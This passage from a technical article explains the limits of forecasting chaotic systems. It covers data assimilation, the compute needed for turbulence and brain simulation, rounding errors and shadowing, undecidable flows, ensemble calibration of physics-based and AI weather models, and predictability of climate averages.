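The first term comes from the starting state and the second from the model. In a long forecast, the model contributes more than the starting state if Q is greater than (a² − 1)P. For a = 2, this happens when Q is greater than about 2.6R. If a is less than 1, the first term shrinks toward zero and only model error remains. A poor starting state is therefore most likely to be the main limit when the system is strongly chaotic and the model is good.

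Weather forecasts have gained from better observations and from better models and assimilation methods. ECMWF compared its operational forecasts with forecasts from ERA5, whose model and assimilation method stay fixed while the observations improve. It measured the lead time at which the anomaly correlation at 500 hectopascals fell below 0.85.

| Forecasts | 2002 | 2022 | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
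| Operational | 5.0 days | 6.3 days | 0.65 days |
| ERA5 | 5.5 days | 5.9 days | 0.2 days |

Better observations thus account for about 0.2 days per decade, and better models and assimilation methods together account for the other 0.45. ECMWF does not separate the contributions of models and assimilation, but it attributes a rapid gain between 2018 and 2020 mainly to a change in assimilation that allowed it to use observations arriving after the calculation had begun. Better starting states therefore probably contributed well over 0.2 days per decade.

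Model error still matters. AIFS extended forecasts by about 0.35 days compared with the best physics-based models in 2023–24, even though it also starts from conventional data assimilation. Some of that gain may come from blurring, which tends to score well on this measure. The starting state seems to offer more room for improvement, because the experiments that cut its error tenfold extended forecasts by three to five days.

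A living brain is much harder to measure than the atmosphere. It has roughly 86 billion neurons, and electrodes implanted in a person can record at most a few thousand of them at once. A typical MRI scan covers the whole brain, but each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The brain's future activity also depends on the strengths of trillions of connections between neurons, and nobody can measure most of these in a living person. In an economy, statistical offices publish total output every few months and revise it later, but most of the plans and expectations of households and firms go unrecorded.

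*Synchronisation in two-dimensional damped-driven Navier-Stokes turbulence* (2025) describes assimilation as a competition between chaos, which expands uncertainty, and observations, which reduce it. Errors in a growing direction that is not observed, directly or indirectly, increase until they saturate. Recording every neuron or household may not be necessary, because there might be few directions in which errors grow. But finding those directions requires a good model, and neither brains nor economies have equations as well tested as those of fluid flow. Sparse observations also make a bad model harder to detect, since adjusting the unobserved variables can make it fit the data.

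## What it costs to simulate from the smallest scales up

Even with measurements of every swirl of air in the atmosphere, a bottom-up simulation would have to follow eddies of every size, from storm systems down to swirls about half a millimetre across. No existing computer comes close to doing this. Some difficulties would remain on a computer of any size, because they come from rounding and from the theory of computation.

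### Counting the grid points

Let L and U be the size and speed of the largest eddies and ν the viscosity of the fluid, so that the Reynolds number is Re = UL/ν. In three-dimensional turbulence, eddies of size ℓ move at a speed of about U(ℓ/L)^(1/3). Their own Reynolds number is therefore

U(ℓ/L)^(1/3) × ℓ/ν = Re (ℓ/L)^(4/3)

Viscosity smooths eddies away once this number falls to about 1, so the smallest eddies have a size of

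η ≈ L Re^(−3/4)

A simulation needs roughly one grid point per smallest eddy in each of three directions, or (L/η)³ = Re^(9/4) points in total. The flow should carry air across no more than about one grid box per time step, so each step can last at most η/U, and one turnover of the largest eddies takes L/η = Re^(3/4) steps. The total work is Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³, so doubling the Reynolds number requires eight times as much computation.

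Simulating one cubic kilometre of the near-ground air that Bandak and colleagues modelled, with L = 1 kilometre and Re of about 230 million, takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ grid points.

The lowest 10 kilometres of the atmosphere have a volume of about 5 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. A grid with points 1 millimetre apart would have a billion points in each cubic metre, or 5 × 10²⁷ in all. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) describes a turbulence simulation with 32,768 points along each side, or 3.5 × 10¹³ in all, on 4,096 nodes of the American supercomputer Frontier. The atmospheric grid would have about 140 trillion times as many points.

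The fastest winds blow at about 100 metres per second, so each step could last only 10 microseconds, and a day would take about 9 billion steps. If each point needs 1,000 arithmetic operations per step, simulating one day of weather would take about 4 × 10⁴⁰ operations. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 10¹⁵ years, or 100,000 times the age of the universe.

Faster chips alone will not close this gap. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erases 64 bits, one simulated day would use at least 8 × 10²¹ joules, about three-quarters of the sunlight the Earth absorbs in a day.

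### Kilometre-scale models

Practical weather models use boxes that are much wider than they are tall. Halving the horizontal spacing doubles the number of boxes in two directions, and the time step has to halve as well, so the amount of computation rises by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025), the atmosphere of the ICON model takes 75-second steps on a 10-kilometre grid and 10-second steps on a 1.25-kilometre grid. The finer grid has 64 times as many boxes and needs 7.5 times as many steps, so it takes 480 times as much computation, close to the factor of 512 expected from three halvings.

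Modellers measure speed in simulated days per day of computing. Klocke and colleagues reached 145.7 with ICON on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SD3*, reached 205.7 on a Chinese machine and describe this as surpassing ICON, though their grid was slightly coarser. The last column of the table uses the factor-of-eight rule to estimate how fast each model would run with a 1.25-kilometre grid on the same computer.

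| Model | Grid spacing | Computer | Simulated days per day | Rescaled to 1.25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM (2023) | 3.25 km | 32,768 graphics processors, Frontier | 458 | 26 |
| ICON (2025) | 1.25 km | 20,480 combined processors, JUPITER | 145.7 | 145.7 |
| SD3 (2026) | 1.5 km | 24,576 graphics processors, China | 205.7 | 119 |
| ARP-GEM2 (2026) | 2.6 km | 110 ordinary nodes, ECMWF | 200 | 22 |

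ICON would still be faster on an equal grid, and it also simulates the ocean's currents, vegetation and the carbon cycle. But Liang and colleagues point out that its record run covered only three simulated hours. SD3 has produced two ten-day forecasts a day since 2021, on a grid that averages 6 kilometres and narrows to 2.5 kilometres over China.

ARP-GEM2 runs on far less hardware. In *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*, Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon (2026) used it to simulate 124 years with about 2% of the annual computing budget of Météo-France, the French weather service. Part of the saving comes from assuming that the pressure at each height balances the weight of the air above, which fails in strong updraughts. The model also took its sea temperatures from a coarser simulation, which let the team run four periods of about 30 years separately.

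The finest global simulation so far has a grid spacing of 220 metres. It used 81,920 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate eight hours, according to *Global statistics of tropical convective circulation*. Muser Press' *220-meter global atmospheric model improves rainfall simulations* (2026) reports that the fine grid removed the unrealistic "popcornlike" bursts of heavy rain that appear in kilometre-scale models. The simulated clouds still depended on the formula the team chose for turbulence too small for the grid to resolve. *Differences in the cloud, precipitation, and convection representation* (Matsugishi, Ohno and Satoh, 2024) estimates that grid spacing must shrink to around 100 metres before simulated rising air currents stop changing with it.

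Low clouds need an even finer grid, because the eddies that sustain them can be only tens of metres across. A spacing of about 10 metres is a common target. That is 125 times finer than ICON's grid, so it would take about two million times as much computation even without thinner layers, and the JUPITER run would take about 37 years to simulate one day. Progress has been quick, however. *A global LES simulation* (Matsugishi, 2023) shows that the finest grid of one Japanese model shrank from 3.5 kilometres in 2007 to 220 metres in 2023, while the computers it ran on became about 12,000 times faster. Going from 220 metres to 10 would require computers about 10,000 times faster again.

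Finer grids help only while the extra detail is right, since wrong small-scale detail can make a large-scale forecast worse.

### The smallest part of a brain

Viscosity sets the smallest scale that matters in a fluid, but nobody knows the corresponding scale for a brain. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects estimates of the computing speed needed for whole brain emulation, or reproducing a brain's activity in software.

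| Level of detail | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹²–10¹⁷ |
| Some nonlinear behaviour inside neurons | 10¹⁶–10¹⁹ |
| Proteins and fine structures within neurons | About 10²¹ |
| Random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ |

A rough calculation gives about the same figure for molecules. A brain contains about 4 × 10²⁵ water molecules. Molecular simulations usually advance by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time because chemical bonds vibrate so quickly, so simulating one second takes about 10¹⁵ steps. At a few hundred operations per molecule per step, the total is about 10⁴³ operations.

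The brain's energy use suggests that thinking requires much less computation than simulating the brain's molecules. An estimate based on Landauer's principle gives 10²²–10²³ operations per second. Nearly all the computation in a molecular simulation would go into tracking random thermal motion, which matters only if the brain amplifies it.

Neurons can behave chaotically, with a Lyapunov time that is typically less than a second. AI Impacts argues that if every level of the brain amplifies errors from the level below, no coarse-grained model could forecast what a particular brain will do. An emulation could still behave like a person without matching that person's next thought, provided that it had the right statistics, but AI Impacts leaves open whether anyone could calculate those. In an informal poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, most neuroscientists put the computing speed needed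 for emulation between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second, a ten-million-fold range.

### Rounding errors and shadow trajectories

Scientific software normally stores numbers to about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest. In a chaotic system, each rounding acts like a new error in the starting state. Errors in Lorenz's 1963 equations grow exponentially at a rate of 0.91 per unit of time, so a rounding error of one part in 10¹⁶ reaches the size of the attractor after about 40 units (ln(10¹⁶)/0.91). Each additional digit delays this by only 2.5 units. Changing the algorithm has a similar effect to changing the precision. *Ultra-chaos* (2021) credits Lorenz with discovering that different algorithms soon produce different trajectories.

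Shijun Liao's method, Clean Numerical Simulation, carries enough extra digits to keep the numerical error negligible for a chosen length of time. For Lorenz's equations, simulating 1,000 time units would take about 400 digits. *Clean Numerical Simulation* (2016) also warns against judging a calculation by whether it conserves energy, because algorithms that conserve it very well can still give unreliable trajectories. Other software calculates guaranteed bounds on the rounding error, but chaos widens those bounds too.

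Weather forecasters can mostly ignore rounding errors, because their measurement errors are far larger. Liang and colleagues reduced the precision of most of SD3's heaviest calculations from about 16 digits to about 7 to make the model faster.

A computed trajectory may also be close to a true trajectory that starts somewhere slightly different, which mathematicians call shadowing. If each computed step of Lorenz's simplified rule (2M below one half, 2 − 2M above it) is wrong by at most ε, we can build such a true trajectory by working backwards from the last computed value through the exact rule, always choosing the earlier value on the same side of one half as the computed one. The rule doubles differences going forwards, so it halves them going backwards. If the true and computed values differ by at most ε at one step, the error in computing that step adds at most another ε, so the values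 at the step before differ by at most (ε + ε)/2 = ε. The true trajectory therefore stays within ε of the computed one for its whole length.

Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen proved that shadowing holds for uniformly hyperbolic systems. In these systems, errors in every direction except along the motion itself grow or shrink exponentially, at no less than some fixed rate everywhere on the attractor. Few realistic models meet this condition. In a model planetary system, for example, every true trajectory has constant total energy, but rounding may add a little energy to the computed trajectory at every step. No true trajectory can then stay near the computed one forever. Shadowing can also fail when errors in one direction grow in some parts of an attractor and shrink in others.

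### Wrong statistics from a correct rule

A shadow trajectory does not guarantee correct statistics, because it may be an unusual one. Lorenz's simplified rule is an extreme example. An ordinary computer stores M as a binary fraction, typically with about 53 digits. Doubling M moves the binary point one place to the right, without rounding. After about 53 steps no fractional digits remain, and from then on M is 0. The computed trajectory is exactly right for its starting value, but almost every real number has endless binary digits and a trajectory that spreads evenly between 0 and 1.

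In 2019, Boghosian, Coveney and Wang studied a similar rule, the generalised Bernoulli map, which multiplies a number by a constant β and keeps only the fractional part. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) cites their work as a demonstration of systematic numerical error. If β is even, the computed values collapse much as they do in Lorenz's rule. If β is not a whole number, they do not collapse, but some long-run averages are wrong by as much as 14%, and extra precision does not fix this. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so every trajectory it computes with a fixed rule must eventually repeat, whereas the true trajectories need not.

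It is unclear how much this matters for large models. Rounding in a weather model affects billions of numbers irregularly, and probably resembles random noise more than an orderly loss of digits. Adding random noise of about 10⁻¹⁶ at each step of Lorenz's rule even prevents the collapse, because it supplies new digits. Most researchers believe that ordinary precision gives correct statistics even when the trajectory is wrong, but the Bernoulli map is a good reason to test this by changing the precision and the algorithm.

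### Questions that no algorithm can settle

In 1990 Cristopher Moore described simple deterministic systems whose long-run behaviour nobody can predict, even when the starting state is known exactly. They work like a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited memory tape. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

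A moving point can simulate such a machine if the digits of its coordinates stand for the symbols on the tape and the rule that moves it changes those digits as the machine would change the symbols. The rule can be chosen so that the point enters a certain region if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always determine whether the point ever enters that region would also solve Turing's problem, so no such algorithm exists. It is still possible to compute the point's first million steps, since only the question of whether it ever enters the region is undecidable.

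*Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) recounts Moore's suggestion that particles in a fluid might follow undecidable paths. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020) proves that they can in a steady, frictionless flow on a three-dimensional sphere. The 2021 paper extends the result from single particles to the evolution of a whole flow. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) extends the work on steady flows to fluids with viscosity. These flows are in specially constructed curved spaces. *Towards a Fluid computer* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2024) also describes examples in ordinary flat space, but those have infinite energy, so no real fluid could flow that way.

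Noise also makes it harder to compute in this way, because it destroys the fine digits that represent the tape. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, proved that a small amount of random noise can make long-run statistics computable in systems where no algorithm could otherwise calculate them. To see why, suppose that noise gives any two states at least a probability p of moving to the same place at the next step. After n steps, at most (1 − p)ⁿ of the difference between any two probability distributions remains. The number of steps needed to approximate the long-run statistics therefore grows only in proportion to the number of correct digits required.

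Real air always contains thermal noise, so these undecidability proofs do not rule out calculating the statistics of the weather. But the calculation may still take impossibly long. If p is tiny, the distributions converge very slowly, and a model atmosphere has about a billion variables. Noise of relative size 10⁻¹² also leaves about 40 usable binary digits in each variable, enough memory for a system to carry out long computations. A laptop is a noisy physical system too, but its circuits correct small disturbances, and often the only practical way to find out what a long program will do is to run it.

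## Forecasting how reliable a forecast will be

A predictability horizon such as 15 days is only a typical value, because errors grow faster from some starting states than from others. Forecasters use an ensemble to estimate how long a particular forecast will stay accurate. The longer the runs stay close together, the longer the forecast is likely to be reliable.

### Equal errors that grow unequally

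Palmer, in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, demonstrates this with Lorenz's 1963 equations. Their attractor has two lobes, one for each direction of circulation, and Palmer treats the lobes as two kinds of weather. He starts equally small clouds of points in three places. One cloud stays together and ends up in one lobe. Another stays together for a while and then stretches, leaving a few points in a different lobe from the rest. The third starts near where paths to the two lobes divide and soon splits.

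The equations for a tiny error (δX, δY, δZ) explain the difference:

dδX/dt = σ(δY − δX)

dδY/dt = (r − Z)δX − δY − XδZ

dδZ/dt = YδX + XδY − bδZ

The growth of an error depends on where the system is, because the current values of X, Y and Z appear as coefficients in the equations for the error. With r = 28, an error in X tends to produce an error of the same sign in Y when Z is small, which enlarges the error in X. When Z is above 28, the resulting error in Y tends to have the opposite sign, and the error in X tends to shrink.

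Smith, Ziehmann and Fraedrich (1999), in *Uncertainty dynamics and predictability in chaotic systems*, measured how much error growth varies in a chaotic system. Based on the Lyapunov exponent, errors should double in 0.77 units of time, but actual doubling times ranged from less than 0.15 to more than 4, with a median of 0.63. Errors took 1.00 units on average to double but only 1.32 to quadruple, so growth comes in bursts. The system also spends 13.4% of its time in a region where every tiny error shrinks.

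### Singular values and singular vectors

Over a fixed period, the linearised equations turn a small starting error δ(0) into a later error δ(t) = Mδ(0), where M is a matrix that depends on the path the system follows. For any such matrix there are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … that satisfy

Mvᵢ = sᵢuᵢ

where the uᵢ are also perpendicular to one another. The singular value sᵢ is the factor by which an error in the direction vᵢ grows, and the singular vectors vᵢ and uᵢ give its direction at the start and the end. The largest singular value belongs to the starting error that grows most.

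Errors can grow for a while even if they eventually die out. Suppose that each step turns an error (a, b) into (0.5a + 2b, 0.5b). Repeating the step many times shrinks every error towards zero, but the first step turns (0, 1) into (2, 0.5), which is about twice as long. The singular values for one step are about 2.1 and 0.12. Lyapunov exponents describe only the long run, so a forecaster interested in the next two days needs the singular values for two days.

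### How forecasting centres build ensembles

A weather model has about a billion variables, and a forecasting centre can run it perhaps 50 times for each forecast. If the centre chose the starting errors at random, the runs might stay close together because the weather was predictable, or because none of the errors happened to point in a fast-growing direction. To make the second case rarer, ECMWF calculates the 50 leading singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics, which are the error patterns that grow most over 48 hours, and adds random combinations of them to the starting states (ECMWF, *IFS Documentation*, 2026). ECMWF measures the size of an error by its energy, and a different measure would give different vectors.

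ECMWF combines these errors with others from 50 parallel assimilation cycles. Each cycle receives the same observations with different random noise added, scaled to each observation's estimated error. The differences between the cycles represent errors that have already grown, while the singular vectors represent errors likely to grow next. ECMWF still needs both, because ensembles based on the assimilation cycles alone have not been reliable enough. During the forecast, ECMWF also randomly varies 27 uncertain elements of the model, such as its treatment of clouds, to represent model errors.

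Forecasters arrived at this design after earlier ones failed. Slingo and Palmer (2011), in *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction*, report that early ensembles with random starting errors spread too little. Using singular vectors to choose the starting errors increased the spread, but not enough. The spread matched the forecast error only after forecasters also represented uncertainty in the model.

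### Testing an ensemble

In a reliable ensemble, the true outcome behaves like one more member. If the members and the truth are independent draws from a distribution with variance σ², the average of n members has a variance of σ²/n. The squared error of that average should therefore be

σ² + σ²/n = σ²(n + 1)/n

Forecasters compare the ensemble's spread with the actual error over many forecasts. A spread-to-error ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident, and a ratio above 1 means it is underconfident.

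To make a rank histogram, forecasters sort the members of each forecast from lowest to highest and count how often the truth falls into each gap, including the two open ends. If the ensemble is reliable, the counts should be about equal. With 50 members there are 51 gaps, so the truth should lie outside the ensemble in 2/51, or about 3.9%, of cases. A U-shaped histogram suggests too little spread, a dome suggests too much, and a slope suggests that the forecasts are systematically too high or too low.

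The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards both accuracy and an honest spread. For an outcome y, it is

CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

where x and x′ run over all the members, including pairs of a member with itself. Lower is better, and for a single forecast the score is simply the size of the error. The table compares two ensembles that both predict 10 °C on average.

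| Observed temperature | Members at 9, 10 and 11 °C | Members at 6, 10 and 14 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 15 °C | 4.56 | 3.22 |

The narrow ensemble scores better than the wide one if the temperature is 10 °C and worse if it is 15 °C. If these are the only two outcomes, the wide ensemble has the better average score when 15 °C occurs more than a third of the time.

An unreliable ensemble can look perfect on average. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, constructed forecasts whose members had twice the standard deviation over time that the truth had. The spread equalled the error, the rank histogram was flat, and the reliability component of the CRPS looked ideal, yet the ensemble predicted extremes far too often. They found a similar pattern in Canada's operational five-day temperature forecasts for the southeastern United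 States. In another constructed example, the spread was too small compared with the error, but the right correction was to pull every member towards the seasonal average, which reduced the spread further.

### How well spread predicts error

Even a perfect ensemble predicts only the typical size of the error. If errors follow a bell curve, the error on a given day is less than half the spread about 38% of the time. Researchers therefore group forecasts by spread and check whether the average squared error rises in proportion.

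Small ensembles fail this check even when they are perfectly reliable. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, show that the slope of squared error against ensemble variance is

slope = V/(V + N)

where V is how much the true variance differs from case to case and N is the noise from estimating it with few members. In one of their artificial set-ups, the formula gives a slope of about 0.24 for 11 members, 0.61 for 51 and 0.89 for 250, instead of the ideal 1. With 11 members, on days when the ensemble's variance is half its average, the mean squared error is still about 88% of its average. Many apparently predictable days look that way by chance.

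Famous storms suggest that ensembles can still give useful warnings. Forty-two hours before the storm Lothar struck Europe in December 1999, the best single forecast showed only a weak trough of low pressure, but a minority of ensemble members showed an intense storm over France. Palmer reports that most members agreed at the same lead time for a severe British storm in October 2002. These cases are weak evidence by themselves because they leave out the times when a few members predicted a storm that never came.

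Ensembles also miss some events completely, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble missed many of the record temperatures that Wessel and colleagues examined in this way. Selecting records favours days that were hotter than forecast, so even a reliable ensemble would do worse on them than on ordinary days. But the learned ensembles missed far fewer of the same records, which means many of the misses were avoidable.

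### Calibration of AI ensembles

ECMWF put a learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). It starts from the same kinds of perturbed states as the physics-based ensemble, and random noise inside the network makes the runs differ further. ECMWF lists excessive spread between runs as one of the ensemble's known faults. For temperatures about 1.5 kilometres up, the spread exceeds the forecast error between days 2 and 8, perhaps because the starting perturbations are the same size as those used for the physics-based model.

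Other learned ensembles vary widely. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) compares a new model, Mosaic, with GenCast and Google DeepMind's FGN. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) tests a climate model on weather forecasts. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tests a system that starts from observations, and *HRRRCast* (2025) tests a regional model.

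| Ensemble | Spread-to-error ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 1.03–1.24 | *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* |
| FGN | 0.89–0.97 | *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* |
| Mosaic | 0.83–0.95 | *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* |
| ACE2.5-ERA5 | 0.96–1.04 from day 3 | *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* |
| End-to-end system | 0.92–0.97, averaged over days 1–10 | *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* |
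| HRRRCast | About 0.6 | *HRRRCast* |

The best of these are close to reliable on average, even though learned models generally lack the rapid growth of small-scale errors. They are also accurate. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) reports a lower (better) CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 targets for 2022. But training on a score like CRPS does not guarantee good calibration. The ACE2.5-ERA5 ensemble had too little spread when its developers removed either of two other design features. The end-to-end system's spread-to-error ratio was only 0.43 to 0.68 at the start of the forecast, so the spread understated the error in its estimate of the present weather.

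An average ratio of 1 can also result from faults that cancel out. *Xaurora* (2026) therefore checks places with large spread separately from places with small spread. Relationships between places need their own test. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) describes a learned model that forecast weekly sea levels well at each of eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, but its predicted correlations between the gauges were worse than those from randomly chosen past data. Such a model could estimate the flood risk in each harbour well and still give a poor estimate of the risk that several flood together.

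### Attractor dimension and weather regimes

Past weather offers other signs of predictability, such as the local dimension of the attractor, which is the number of independent directions in which similar states lie around the present one. To estimate it, one counts the past states within some distance of the present one, then halves the distance and counts again. The local dimension is 2 if a quarter of the states remain and 3 if an eighth remain. A lower dimension leaves the weather fewer ways to develop, which should make it easier to forecast.

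Dimension is an indirect sign of predictability, because it describes how states are arranged, not how fast they separate. The Lorenz attractor consists of thin sheets, so its dimension stays near 2, but error-doubling times on it vary more than 25-fold. Estimating dimension also requires past states that closely match the current one, and the whole atmosphere almost never provides them. Researchers can find more matches by comparing only large-scale patterns, but those leave out details that may matter.

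Weather regimes are large-scale patterns that recur and often persist, such as a "blocking" high that holds back the usual westerly winds. The weather is easier to forecast while a regime lasts, but the regime's beginning or end may be hard to predict. ECMWF cites a case in which forecasts using singular vectors captured a major change to blocking and those using random starting errors did not. Slingo and Palmer describe a similar difference in predictability between the start and decay of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Its start is hard to forecast because it depends on bursts of wind, while its decay depends more on slow ocean movements.

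### Acting only when the forecast is reliable

An automated system could use an ensemble to decide when to act. Palmer illustrates the basic rule with a builder who lost 3,000 square yards of concrete to frost after a forecast minimum of 5 degrees. If waiting costs C, frost would cause a loss L and the probability of frost is p, the builder should lay the concrete only if pL is less than C, or

p < C/L

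If waiting costs £1,000 and ruined concrete costs £20,000, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 5%. An ensemble of 50 forecasts is barely large enough for that decision, because if the true chance of frost is 6%, about one ensemble in 20 will contain no frost. For a disaster that would cost 10,000 times as much as waiting, the limit is 0.01%. Ruling out a higher chance with the same confidence would take about 30,000 forecasts with no disaster in any of them, even if the ensemble were perfectly calibrated.

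Overconfidence makes the rule much more dangerous. Gallant (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, tested a learned ensemble for river flow. Its errors were about twice its spread at ordinary flows and up to four times its spread at the highest. Suppose a river will flood if its flow exceeds the forecast by more than three times the spread. If errors follow a bell curve, the ensemble implies about a 0.1% chance of flooding. The true chance is about 7% if errors are twice the spread and 23% if they are four times.

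The same ensemble ranked its forecasts almost perfectly from most to least certain, so a designer could easily have trusted it. A ranking is enough to choose the safest of several days, but deciding whether any of them is safe enough requires the actual probability. Acting only when the spread is small also selects days when the ensemble underestimated the spread by chance.

Past tests of a forecast system may not apply in unprecedented conditions. Slingo and Palmer report that the British seasonal forecast for the winter of 2009–10 gave a 20% chance of a cold winter when calibrated on the previous 40 years, but more than 40% when calibrated on the previous 10. If every member of an ensemble leaves out a process that matters only in new conditions, the members can agree closely and all be wrong.

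A system could be designed not to act when the present state differs too much from its past data. But a state with many variables is always new in some respect, so the designer must decide which differences matter, and that requires some knowledge of how the system behaves in the new conditions. Inaction can also cause harm. If a system that controls a dam keeps the gates shut during unprecedented rain because it rates its forecast as unreliable, the reservoir may overflow.

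## Which averages and totals stay predictable

Forecasters in Europe can predict that July will be warmer than January without knowing today's weather, even though they cannot predict whether it will rain in three weeks. At 50 degrees north, more than four times as much sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere in mid-July as in mid-January, which shifts the whole range of weather that can occur. In central England, where temperature records go back to 1659, even the warmest January, which averaged 7.5 °C, was colder than the coldest July, which averaged 13.4 °C.

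### Two kinds of prediction

In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) defined climate as the statistics of the weather over a long but finite period, and distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first kind is about how those statistics will change from one period to the next, such as whether the coming winter will be colder than normal. The second kind is about how they would differ under other external conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, and not about whether or when those conditions will occur. Later researchers widened the first kind to include any forecast that starts from the present state, even tomorrow's weather.

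A forecast of the first kind fails once errors in the starting state have grown too large. A prediction of the second kind does not depend on the starting state if the system has only one set of long-run statistics. It requires knowledge of the external conditions and a model that produces the right statistics from them. Mathematically, it predicts how the invariant measure changes with those conditions.

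Averages also have predictability horizons. Lorenz pointed out that averaging cannot make an irregular series periodic, so nobody can predict the sequence of climate states infinitely far ahead. But the horizon may lengthen with the averaging period. For example, annual averages might be predictable two years ahead and ten-year averages twenty years ahead.

### Averaging over time and over many parts

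Suppose that N quantities each have variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

If the quantities are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/N, so averaging 10,000 of them makes the typical fluctuation 100 times smaller. If ρ is just 0.01, the typical fluctuation never falls below a tenth of σ, and adding more quantities beyond the first few hundred barely reduces it. Correlation limits averages over time in a similar way. A month contains far fewer than 30 independent days, because each day's weather resembles the next day's.

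Climate simulations are more predictable when averaged over larger areas. *Volcano–climate interactions* examines simulations of the years after the eruptions of 1809 and 1815. Runs with the same forcing had nearly the same global average temperature, but they differed more over smaller regions.

An average can be easy to predict without any forecasting skill. The average of a million die rolls will be very close to 3.5, and no forecaster can do much better than that guess. A guess like this may be enough to check that a total will stay below a safe limit. To beat the long-run average, a forecaster has to know how the coming period will differ from a typical one, and that information comes mainly from slow components and external forcing.

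### Slow components and external forcing

The ocean's surface temperature changes more slowly than the weather above it. If a region tends to be wetter when the tropical Pacific is warm, a forecaster who expects the Pacific to stay warm for three months can forecast a higher chance of a wet season without predicting individual storms. Deser and Phillips (2023), in *A range of outcomes*, report that forecasts of El Niño generally have skill for one to two years. The limit is about five years for slower swings in Pacific temperatures and ten years for those in the Atlantic.

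Eventually, changes in forcing reveal more about the future than the starting state does. Branstator and Teng (2010), in *Two Limits of Initial-value Decadal Predictability in a CGCM*, measured when this happens in one climate model. They ran 40 simulations from the year 2000 with rising greenhouse gases. The ocean, land and sea ice were identical at the start, and only the atmosphere differed. They then measured information using relative entropy:

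R = ∫ P(s) log₂[P(s)/Q(s)] ds

P is a probability distribution over states s, and Q is the distribution it is compared with. R is zero if the two are the same. If they start as identical bell curves, moving P's average by one standard deviation raises R to 0.72 bits, and halving P's spread instead raises it to 0.46 bits.

Branstator and Teng measured the influence of the starting state by comparing the forecasts with the climate the model would have in the same year whatever its starting state. They measured the influence of forcing by comparing that climate with the climate at the start. For temperatures in the top 300 metres of the ocean, the starting state provided more information than forcing for about seven years. It had no remaining influence after about a decade.

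These limits may not hold for the real ocean, and they depend on which quantity is being predicted. In the same model, the starting state mattered much less for global average temperature. *A Framework to Determine the Limits of Achievable Skill* finds that an ideal starting state would improve predictions of annual temperatures near the surface mainly in the first two years.

### Forecasts three and four weeks ahead

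Averaging and slow components both help with forecasts beyond two weeks. In *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) predicted average temperature, total precipitation and average sea-level pressure for days 19–25 and days 26–32, rather than the weather on any particular day. They predicted temperature and precipitation only over land. The grid boxes were 1.5 degrees wide, or about 170 kilometres at the equator. For each box, the forecast gave the probability that the week's value would fall into each fifth of the range recorded at that time of year over the previous 20 years.

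The team scored the forecasts with

RPSS = 1 − [Σ(F_k − O_k)² for the forecast] / [Σ(F_k − O_k)² for climatology]

F_k is the predicted probability of a value below the k-th boundary between fifths, and O_k is 1 if the value fell below it and 0 otherwise. The sums cover all boundaries, places and dates. Climatology gives every fifth a 20% chance and scores 0, while a perfect forecast scores 1. A forecaster who could reliably give the fifths chances of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% every week, or the same chances in reverse, would score about 0.08.

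The method corrects existing forecasts in two ways and averages the results. The first correction estimates a model's usual errors for each place and time of year, and the second blends the forecast with recent weather and long-term averages. The table gives the scores for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from 2016 to 2024.

| Version of the forecast | Temperature | Pressure | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
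| Uncorrected | Below 0 | Below 0 | 0.023 |
| ECMWF's usual correction | 0.07–0.10 | 0.06–0.11 | About 0 |
| New correction | 26–37% higher than the usual correction | 16–32% higher | About 0.07 |

The advance in these forecasts is higher and more consistent skill, especially for precipitation. Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, an MIT News article on the version in *Nature*, overstates this by describing them as the first to beat climatological averages at two to six weeks. ECMWF's usual correction already beat those averages for temperature and pressure, and the tests ended at day 32.

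A live competition in autumn 2025 provides the best evidence, because the entrants had to submit forecasts before the weather occurred. The team's entry came first for all three quantities in both weeks, ahead of 34 other teams. The precipitation forecasts from all six participating weather centres scored worse than climatology.

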